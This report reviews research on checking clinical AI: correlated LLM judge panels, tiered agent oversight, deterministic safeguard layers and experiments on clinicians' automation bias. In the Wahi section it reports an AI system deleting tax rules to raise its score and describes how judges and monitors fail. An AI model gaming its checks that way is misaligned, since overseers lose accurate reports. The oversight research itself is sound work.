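Effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would amount to only about 2.6 independent votes (1 ÷ 0.391). The majority was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single judge (71.8%). On a second set of questions, the majority did worse than the best judge (77.7% vs. 84.2%). When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of questions, so a unanimous vote is a poor reason to skip human review.

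Many of these questions are ambiguous, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" are reasonable disagreement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were again worth about two independent votes on a task with fixed answers.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the panel to 32 models and still found only about two effective votes by the same measure. The paper also found that, in panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones made the panel more diverse and slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, so choosing checkers from the top of a ranking is not the best policy.

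In radiology, Wind and colleagues tested groups of three models that voted. All three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions when they had no sources, and on 6.5% when they had retrieved passages. High-risk errors were also concentrated, with between 53% and 97% of the 34 models making one on each of the 15 worst questions. The covariance term in the joint-miss formula captures this overlap, and almost any second model would be a weak check on such questions.

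Panels can still be worthwhile. NOHARM found that teams of AI agents did better than general-purpose models, and *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) reports a benefit from councils of four models on 100 written eye cases. A panel easily beats its average member, so an organisation that already knows which model is best for its task should compare the panel with that model.

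### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, modelled their checker on the chain of seniority in a hospital. Tiered Agentic Oversight (TAO) works in five steps:

1. A recruiter model decides which roles the case needs, such as nurse, pharmacist or cardiologist.
2. A router model assigns the roles to tiers, with up to three agents in the first, two in the second and one in the third.
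3. Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a yes-or-no flag for escalation. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case.
4. If any agent raises the flag, or the tier's consensus does, the case goes up. The higher tier can accept it or return it with feedback.
5. A final model combines all the opinions into a decision.

In one case, a doctor asked for a short text message apologising to a dialysis patient for prescribing the wrong drugs. The first and second tiers both rated the case high-risk and passed it up, and the final rating was critical. TAO recommended investigating the error and its effects immediately, whereas a system that only did what the doctor asked would have written the apology.

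The agents are general-purpose models told to play roles, so the "nurse" and the "cardiologist" may be the same model. Kim, Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that such agents can make correlated errors.

They tested TAO on five healthcare safety benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, it had the best result on all five:

| Benchmark | What it measures | One model, plain prompt | Next-best method | TAO |
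|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Responses to unethical medical requests, scored 1 to 5 | 4.42 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| Red teaming | Appropriate responses to difficult medical prompts | 48.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SafetyBench | Right answers about physical and mental health | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Medical Triage | Choices that match a specified ethical principle | 53.2% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Safe responses to manipulative images and text | 84.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |

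Only the margins on red teaming and triage are more than about one point, and Kim, Jeong and colleagues did not test any of the margins for statistical significance. The triage set has 62 scenarios, so if each counts equally, a lead of 4.9 points is about three scenarios. The triage score measures whether the system followed a given principle, such as fairness or risk aversion, not whether patients got the right priority. MedSafetyBench and MM-SafetyBench measure how a system handles improper requests and tricks, not honest mistakes. The MedSafetyBench result is also unclear, because the paper describes lower scores as safer but marks the highest as best.

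TAO's lead also varied with the underlying model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, TAO was 8.2 points ahead on red teaming, its largest margin. With OpenAI's o3, it was 1.8 points ahead on triage and tied with a debate between models on SafetyBench. When run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, TAO cost about six times as much as a single plain prompt and took about five times as long.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues then changed parts of TAO to see which ones affected its score, mostly using MedSafetyBench. Putting every agent in the same tier lowered the score, and removing the first tier lowered it more than removing either of the others. But the first tier had three agents and the third had one, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the agents' position from the effect of their number.

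Using the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above did almost as well as using the strongest in every tier. This makes sense, because a case that the first tier fails to flag never reaches the others. This arrangement is the reverse of a hospital hierarchy and goes against the usual advice to save money by screening with a cheap model.

### The test with doctors

Six doctors took part in a study of TAO, described in the paper's appendix. For each of 20 triage scenarios, a doctor first made a decision alone. The doctor then saw a flowchart of the agents' opinions along with TAO's recommendation, and rated whether human review had been necessary and whether the recommendation was appropriate.

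TAO alone was right on 8 of the 20 scenarios, or 40%, and the doctors alone averaged 51.8%. With the doctors' feedback, TAO was right on 12, or 60%. The feedback corrected four of its 12 errors, a catch rate of 33%, and turned none of its eight right answers into wrong ones.

On these numbers the combination beat both the doctors and TAO, which would be synergy, but four changed answers are weak evidence. If feedback were as likely to make a right answer wrong as to correct a wrong one, all four changes would be corrections one time in 16. With only eight right answers that feedback could have made wrong, the true rate of false overrides could be as high as about 30%. The appendix doesn't explain how the doctors' feedback entered TAO's decisions, so another hospital could not repeat the procedure.

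The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case needed human review (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed little on whether the recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on how well TAO had dealt with the safety risks (−0.10). When experts disagree this much, a benchmark with a single right answer per case hides the uncertainty about what that answer should be.

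TAO tended to request human review when its agents were more confident. The score measures an agent's confidence in its own assessment of the risk, and TAO had rated most cases with confidence above 0.90 as high or critical risk. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would miss many of these, so it needs a separate rule for cases where an error would cause serious harm.

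### Rules that outrank the judge

Wahi concludes that a model judge should advise and fixed rules should decide. Wahi's five deterministic layers, meaning layers that code and settings control, protect changes to an AI system's instructions. They don't check individual pieces of advice, so a hospital would use them when it updates its system:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sealed environment | Runs tests where the AI system can't reach stored answers |
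| Restricted roles | Prevents the model that proposes a change from applying it, and clears its memory between rounds |
| Mechanical checks | Reject changes that are too large, break the output format or add forbidden instructions |
| Held-out cases | Show whether an improvement extends to cases that the models have not seen |
| Impossible cases | Trigger an audit if the AI system passes a case that no honest analysis could pass |

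A mechanical rejection always overrides the judge's approval. Over about 50 rounds of changes, the layers rejected or reversed changes 13 times. In six of these cases, the mechanical checks and the judge had both let through a change that then made results worse. One such change cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Only rerunning the test cases revealed the damage, which is a good reason to keep a set of labelled cases and rerun them after every update.

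The labels need checking too. In one suite, a fault in the import software marked contracts as compliant although human reviewers had found violations. When the AI system correctly flagged missing tax clauses, the judge counted this as an error, and the software deleted the tax rules to improve the score.

Wahi lists 11 kinds of failure and marks three as open, with no mechanical fix. The open ones include ranking trivial faults above serious ones and rejecting sound reasoning because its wording differs from the reference. Leniency has only a partial remedy, which Wahi has not measured. These failures concern meaning and importance, so they are where a stack most needs a competent person. Wahi's evidence is a field report on one family of models, and most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

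### From the benchmark to the clinic

Benchmarks often contain a much larger share of difficult cases than ordinary work does, and this changes what a flag means. Take an invented checker that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones:

| | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| Clinic | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

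The checker is equally good in both rows, but staff in the clinic get more than two false alarms for every real error. If each false alarm takes five minutes to dismiss, that is about eight hours of work per 1,000 answers, and people may start to ignore the flags. An accuracy score doesn't measure this workload or its effect on staff. TAO's benchmark scores also don't show separately how many errors the higher tiers corrected and how many right answers they changed to wrong ones.

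Benchmarks also don't usually measure how people act on the result. A flag helps the patient only if a person notices it, works out what is wrong and improves the decision. Apart from the 20 scenarios in the TAO study, none of these tests measured whether that happened.

The last gap concerns how much the checker's errors overlap with the reviewer's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals measure this overlap. Current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require them to. The paper notes that in breast screening, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

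## How often reviewers catch planted AI errors

To test whether people catch wrong AI advice, researchers usually plant the errors themselves. They take cases with known answers, attach wrong advice to some and right advice to others, and record what reviewers decide. If they choose at random which cases get wrong advice, neither set is harder on average, so any systematic difference in the decisions must come from the advice.

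Measuring the harm done by wrong advice takes a group that works without advice, or a record of what the same people thought before they saw it. Suppose radiologists rate 45% of films correctly when the advice is wrong and 80% when it is right. The advice clearly influences them, but these figures don't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because the radiologists might have rated only 50% of the films with wrong advice correctly on their own.

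The method of planting errors comes from aviation research. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits Mosier and Skitka with introducing the concept of automation bias. Skitka's flight simulation included a group that received no advice, which many later experiments lack. Errors were much rarer than in most of the medical experiments that followed, with only six in 100 events going unannounced.

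### Wrong suggestions on images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

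Surgeons did about as badly in an experiment on robotic surgery. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a surgical newsletter article, reports that 19 surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong AI suggestions for where to cut, catching 39%. They accepted 76.9% of the correct suggestions.

Both experiments measured false overrides as well as catches, and false overrides turned out to be common. The radiologists misrated about one mammogram in five even with the right answer on the screen. The last column of this table applies the earlier break-even rule to both groups:

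| Reviewers | Catch rate | False override rate | Review beats the AI alone if more than this share of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | 19% | 43% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Surgeons | 39% | up to 23% | 37% or less |

(The surgeons' false override rate is an upper limit because a surgeon who rejects a good suggestion may still choose a good incision.)

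In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so accepting every one would have been right 70% of the time. The very experienced radiologists were right slightly more often, about 71% of the time, but the inexperienced ones were right only about 62% of the time. Based on the published figures for the surgeons, roughly three in ten of the suggestions they received were wrong. Accepting all of them would have been right about 69% of the time, compared with 65% for the surgeons' own decisions to accept or reject.

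If the very experienced radiologists kept the same catch and false override rates with a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would correct 23 errors in 1,000 mammograms and introduce 168 new ones. They would probably learn to trust a system that good, and some of the new errors would be harmless because neighbouring BI-RADS categories can lead to the same follow-up. Still, the best ratio of catch rate to false override rate in these two experiments was 2.6, compared with 30 for the hypothetical X-ray reviewer described earlier.

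An AI system can also mislead people by marking nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also fixated on the cancers less and for a shorter time. Cymek and colleagues suspected a similar loss of attention among students who checked circuit boards after a robot had inspected them, but didn't measure it.

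Wrong AI advice sometimes changes how doctors manage a patient even when they interpret the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents in breast imaging assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category and then chose how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they changed the management to follow the AI. An experiment that recorded only the categories would have missed much of this harm. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, happened in only 4.3% of evaluations.

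### Wrong advice on written cases

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, compared wrong advice with no advice. The study's 457 clinicians read about patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. According to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, the first two cases came without AI advice to establish a baseline, and the next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one.

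Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points above the baseline, and biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. The loss from a biased prediction was therefore about two and a half times the gain from a standard one. If those effects stayed the same whatever the mix, the clinicians would be more accurate with the AI than without it as long as fewer than about 28% of its predictions were biased. This is a test of augmentation, whereas the table above compares reviewers to the AI alone.

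The explanations were images that marked what the model had relied on, so they should have exposed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw the images still did not regain the accuracy they had lost. To catch the error, a clinician has to know that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, notice that the model has used it, and then discount a prediction that may look plausible for other reasons.

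In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o available. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

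Physicians offered flawed ChatGPT recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That figure covers all six cases, but both groups had sound advice in three of them. If the whole loss came from the other three, it averaged about 28 points across those cases. Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it, so the loss was probably larger still among those who read the wrong advice.

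All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. An untrained group might have done even worse. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial also can't show whether flawed recommendations made physicians perform worse than they would have on their own, or only worse than colleagues who got good advice.

### Errors that a real model made

Rosbach and colleagues used a working model and did not alter its mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the model's estimates on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

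With the model's help, the experts' average error in estimating the percentage of tumour cells fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample reaches 25% tumour cells, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. On that question, the experts switched from their first answer to the model's in 67 of 560 assessments. Switching corrected a wrong answer 29 times and replaced a correct one 38 times.

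A regression helps to explain how this happened. In the second round, the experts gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the model's estimate 0.44. An expert who first thought 20% and then saw a wrong estimate of 40% would end up at roughly 29%, on the wrong side of the threshold, despite giving the model's estimate less weight than their own. Psychologists call this pull towards a figure someone has just seen "anchoring".

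Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 bad reversals as an automation bias rate of 7%. This isn't comparable with the 80% of wrong suggestions that inexperienced radiologists failed to overcome, because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the model was right and those in which the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate would be higher if it counted only assessments in which an expert who was initially right received wrong advice. But no group did the task twice without the model, so some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between two looks at the same image.

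### Failing to learn that a system is wrong

Reviewers who miss a single error might still eventually notice that a system keeps making the same one. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 people who reported working as physicians. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an unproven drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. After every decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

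The labels were false. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, though the correct rating was 50 for both.

By following the AI's labels, the physicians produced evidence that seemed to support those labels. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because fewer of the others got the drug. Anyone who counted recoveries by label would conclude that the AI was right. A physician could see the AI's error only by comparing the treated patients in the two groups. A hospital that monitors an AI system could be misled in the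 same way if the system's advice determines who gets treated.

In the second experiment, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when it was zero for both. The AI labels account only for the gap between the two ratings. People often overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and because every physician saw labels, the experiment can't show how highly they would have rated the drug without them.

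Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been partly reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. This defence is good for the first few patients but weaker by the sixtieth.

### Rejecting or discounting good advice

Experiments with planted errors reveal over-reliance more readily than under-reliance, because rejecting wrong advice always looks like good judgement. To study under-reliance, researchers need an AI system that performs better than its users.

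In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, and the rest had only the usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. All 22 surviving transcripts show that the physicians used GPT-4, but they gained almost none of its advantage over physicians working without it.

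Under-reliance is only one possible reason for the gap. The researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own prompts and may never have received the better answer. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to count from the transcripts how often physicians rejected a correct diagnosis from GPT-4. The size of the gap is also uncertain. It rests on three runs of the model over six cases, and the adjusted difference from the physicians without GPT-4 was 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30. The trial took place in late 2023, and models have improved greatly since then, which makes ignoring any good advice more harmful.

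People can also give AI advice too little weight and lean on it too much in the same task. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers behind a fact-checking experiment of this kind said that when the AI was very confident, people who had access to its score did worse than the AI would have alone. If the AI's confidence is reliable, the cases where it is very confident are the ones to settle automatically.

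*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers were stricter with an AI system's work than with a colleague's. Each teacher saw a pupil's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was correct. Each teacher was randomly told that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

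Teachers corrected suggested marks that were too harsh less when the marks were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. Their own marks were on average 1.58 points from the fair mark with the AI label and 1.38 with the colleague label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested marks were lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

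The suggested marks were wrong by three points, and the teachers could find the error by counting ticks. Their own marks were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points, and this varied by only a few tenths of a point depending on who had supposedly suggested the mark. Most of the remaining error may therefore come from seeing any suggested mark at all. But no group marked the work unaided, so part of it could reflect different views of what the work deserved.

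Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left harsh AI marks alone because harshness made the AI seem competent. The evidence for this is weak, because the teachers gave their opinion of the marker only after marking the work, and in both versions they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's.

### Who is misled most

In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as much wrong AI advice as inexperienced ones, but still missed over half of it. Inexperienced radiologists were also much more likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

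The authors of *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern when nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. Some scans contained a harmless feature that the AI had marked as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. These are the readings in which a reader rated such a scan unremarkable:

| Readers | Without AI | With a false alarm from the AI |
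|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The very experienced readers seem unaffected here, but there were only a few of them. The comparison also covers only false alarms, and a reader who can dismiss a mark on a harmless vessel may still overlook an aneurysm that the AI has not marked.

Experience looks less useful outside image reading. Goulas and colleagues found that the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the estimates for some groups overlap too much to be sure that they differ. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians made the same mistakes as members of the public had in the team's earlier tests. Nobody had experience of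 the invented disease in that research, whereas radiologists have read thousands of images much like the next one. Practice at the specific judgement being checked may protect people better than seniority does.

Under time pressure, the pathologists gave in to wrong advice no more often, but they made larger errors when they did. Half of their images came with a ten-second countdown. They made 19 bad reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but their estimates in those reversals were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. They also gave the model's estimates more weight when they had to hurry. With so few reversals, the study could have missed a moderate change in how often they happen, and a countdown doesn't reproduce the pressure of a long queue at the end of a shift well.

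Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the model slightly less. But having the model's help raised their average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5, and the more confident they felt with that help, the more they relied on the model. A reviewer's confidence after seeing the advice is therefore poor evidence that the review was independent.

None of these experiments varied task difficulty while keeping everything else the same. The teachers' results show that reviewers can miss errors even when checking is easy. Difficulty must still matter in at least one way, because a reviewer who can't solve a case has no answer of their own to compare with the advice.

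### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

Errors are far more common in these experiments than they would be in a system fit for use. About 30% of the advice given to the radiologists and surgeons was wrong. Half of the recommendations given to one of Qazi and colleagues' groups were flawed, and Goulas and colleagues showed teachers only incorrect marks. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In laboratory search tasks, people miss a larger proportion of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

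Part of the effect is a matter of sensible caution. A reviewer who has a slight doubt about some advice should act on it if half of the advice is wrong, and usually ignore it if almost all of the advice is right. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, makes this precise. Suppose that each piece of advice gives the reviewer a feeling of doubt, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 for right advice and 1.5 for wrong advice. A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should override the advice when the doubt exceeds:

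Threshold = 1.5 ÷ 2 + ln(right answers ÷ wrong answers) ÷ 1.5

The rarer the errors, the higher the threshold. This invented reviewer is equally perceptive in every row:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Threshold | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 30% | 1.31 | 57% | 9% |
| 5% | 2.71 | 11% | 0.3% |

In an experiment with 30% wrong advice, this reviewer would catch more than half of the errors. In a clinic with 5% wrong advice, the same reviewer would catch one in nine, which would be the best approach if a missed error and a false override did equal harm. If a missed error did ten times as much harm, the best threshold at 5% would fall to 1.18, and the reviewer would catch 63% of errors and wrongly override 12% of correct advice. An organisation can therefore counter this part of the effect by making clear which errors matter most, but this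 also leads to more false overrides.

The other part is lost attention (Bainbridge's vigilance problem), which instructions are less likely to fix. The fact-checkers made less effort when the AI was confident, and the mammogram readers looked less at cancers the AI had missed. In the mathematics above, inattention moves the two bell curves closer together, so the reviewer catches fewer errors at any given rate of false overrides.

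*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that when software sorts mammograms by risk, the radiologist's list contains more cancers than usual, which may change how readily they call something abnormal without their noticing. If so, a catch rate measured on an ordinary list would not apply to the sorted one, even with the same radiologist and software.

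None of the medical experiments here tested the same reviewers on the same cases both when wrong advice was common and when it was rare. So the low-prevalence effect is a good reason to expect lower catch rates in practice, but it gives no figure for how much lower.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

Real AI errors tend to occur in hard cases, whereas an experimenter can plant an error anywhere. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors in easy cases and 30% in hard ones. If an experimenter spreads the errors equally over both, the catch rate is 60%. If four in five of a real model's errors occur in hard cases, the rate is 42%. Random planting removes the tendency of the model and the reviewer to fail on the same cases, which is the main threat to layered review according to the joint-miss equation. Using a model's own errors, as Rosbach and colleagues did, preserves this tendency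 but gives up some control, because the cases with wrong advice may be harder than the others even without the advice.

Other differences could raise or lower the catch rate. Volunteers who know that researchers are watching may check more carefully than they would at work, or less carefully because no patient will suffer if they are wrong. Someone who sees several obvious errors within an hour may become suspicious of the system, while a clinician who has used a reliable one for a year may have stopped checking for errors. Clinicians at work can also examine the patient, ask a colleague or order another test, which most of these experiments didn't allow.

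*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats findings from simulated reading experiments and from trials without the necessary comparison group as signals to investigate further. It concludes that reliance on AI can impair doctors' performance, but that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. That caution is fair for the size of the effect, but there is stronger evidence that the effect exists. Jabbour's and Qazi's teams both randomised what clinicians saw, and accuracy fell in both experiments when the advice was flawed.

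An organisation that needs to know its own reviewers' catch rate could plant errors in their ordinary work, rarely enough not to put them on alert, and intercept any they miss before a patient is affected. Estimating a catch rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 100 planted errors. If one case in 100 contained a planted error, the reviewers would have to get through almost 10,000 cases.

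## Experiments on ways to improve human review

A method for helping reviewers catch AI errors can look successful just because it makes them accept less advice overall, including correct advice. A fair test therefore needs to measure separately how reviewers respond to wrong advice and to correct advice.

Agreement with wrong advice is a poor measure of over-reliance by itself. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI system produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a random selection. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% of the time if they couldn't, a gap that could be due to chance.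 Doctors can't over-rely on advice they never saw, so much of the agreement in these deliberately difficult cases probably arose because the doctors and the AI independently made the same mistakes. Reducing over-reliance would not prevent those mistakes.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Before AI, doctors used cognitive forcing in the form of checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. The researchers reasoned that people rarely examine each recommendation and its explanation, because this takes effort, and instead rely on a general impression of the system's competence. They expected that making people stop and think would break this habit.

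Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals because it had failed to recognise that ingredient. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make a choice before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table gives the share of meals for which participants picked the right ingredient to replace:

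| | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Advice with cognitive forcing | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

(The figures for "AI right" are a rough calculation from the other two columns.)

Forcing helped people catch errors. They followed wrong advice 48% of the time instead of 64%, and nearly all of that difference came from giving right answers rather than making other mistakes. But they apparently also used right advice less, and overall they did no better than people who saw the advice immediately. If both effects stayed the same, forcing would lower accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 80% of the time. On the meals the AI got wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

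The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer making people judge first over making them wait briefly. People who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A hospital that lets staff choose the design they find most pleasant could therefore let more errors through.

Forcing may also help some reviewers more than others. When the advice was wrong, success at the harder task of getting both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoy demanding thinking. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed most clearly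 among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

### When the AI gets worse during the session

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested having people judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, using a system that became less accurate during the experiment. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own.

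Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is the share of AI errors that participants caught. Those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%, and those who judged first caught 52%. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for this gap is roughly −2 to 27 points, so the experiment is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

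Among participants who judged first, the accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same throughout. Once the AI became unreliable, those answers were more accurate than their final ones, so people were giving up correct answers they had already recorded. Their confidence in their first answers fell as the AI got worse, even though their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI, possibly because of the 96% figure.

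Only six of the 48 participants reported the decline unprompted, and only 18 did so when asked directly whether the system had changed. In the last block, the picture of the sound on the screen didn't even match the recording. (This also makes the last block hard to interpret, because the mismatch may have affected people's answers in its own right.)

A hospital could still use physicians' first judgements to detect a failing AI. Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time on their own and make their mistakes independently of the AI. When the AI is 90% accurate, their first answers will match its answers on 70% of recordings. If its accuracy drops to zero, they will match on only 25%. Software could flag this drop even if no physician had noticed a problem. Final answers would be much less useful for this because the AI has already influenced them.

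Schlicker and colleagues point out that judging first might also preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes more time. Their experiment was too short to test the effect on skill.

### Does it matter who goes first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared having the AI or the clinician analyze a case first. They used a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a doctor, and seventy US clinicians worked through written cases. In one group, the AI gave its analysis first. In the other, clinicians wrote their own answers using conventional resources, then gave them to the AI and could revise them after its reply.

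| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research consistent with this, in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians much more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards.

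This contradicts Buçinca and colleagues less than it seems to. An AI that scores 87% will usually outperform a clinician who scores 75%, so a viewing order that makes clinicians more receptive to its advice should raise their scores. The meal experiment singled out cases where being receptive was a mistake. Everett and colleagues did not report scores separately for right and wrong advice, so the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first may have been better at using it, more easily misled by it, or both.

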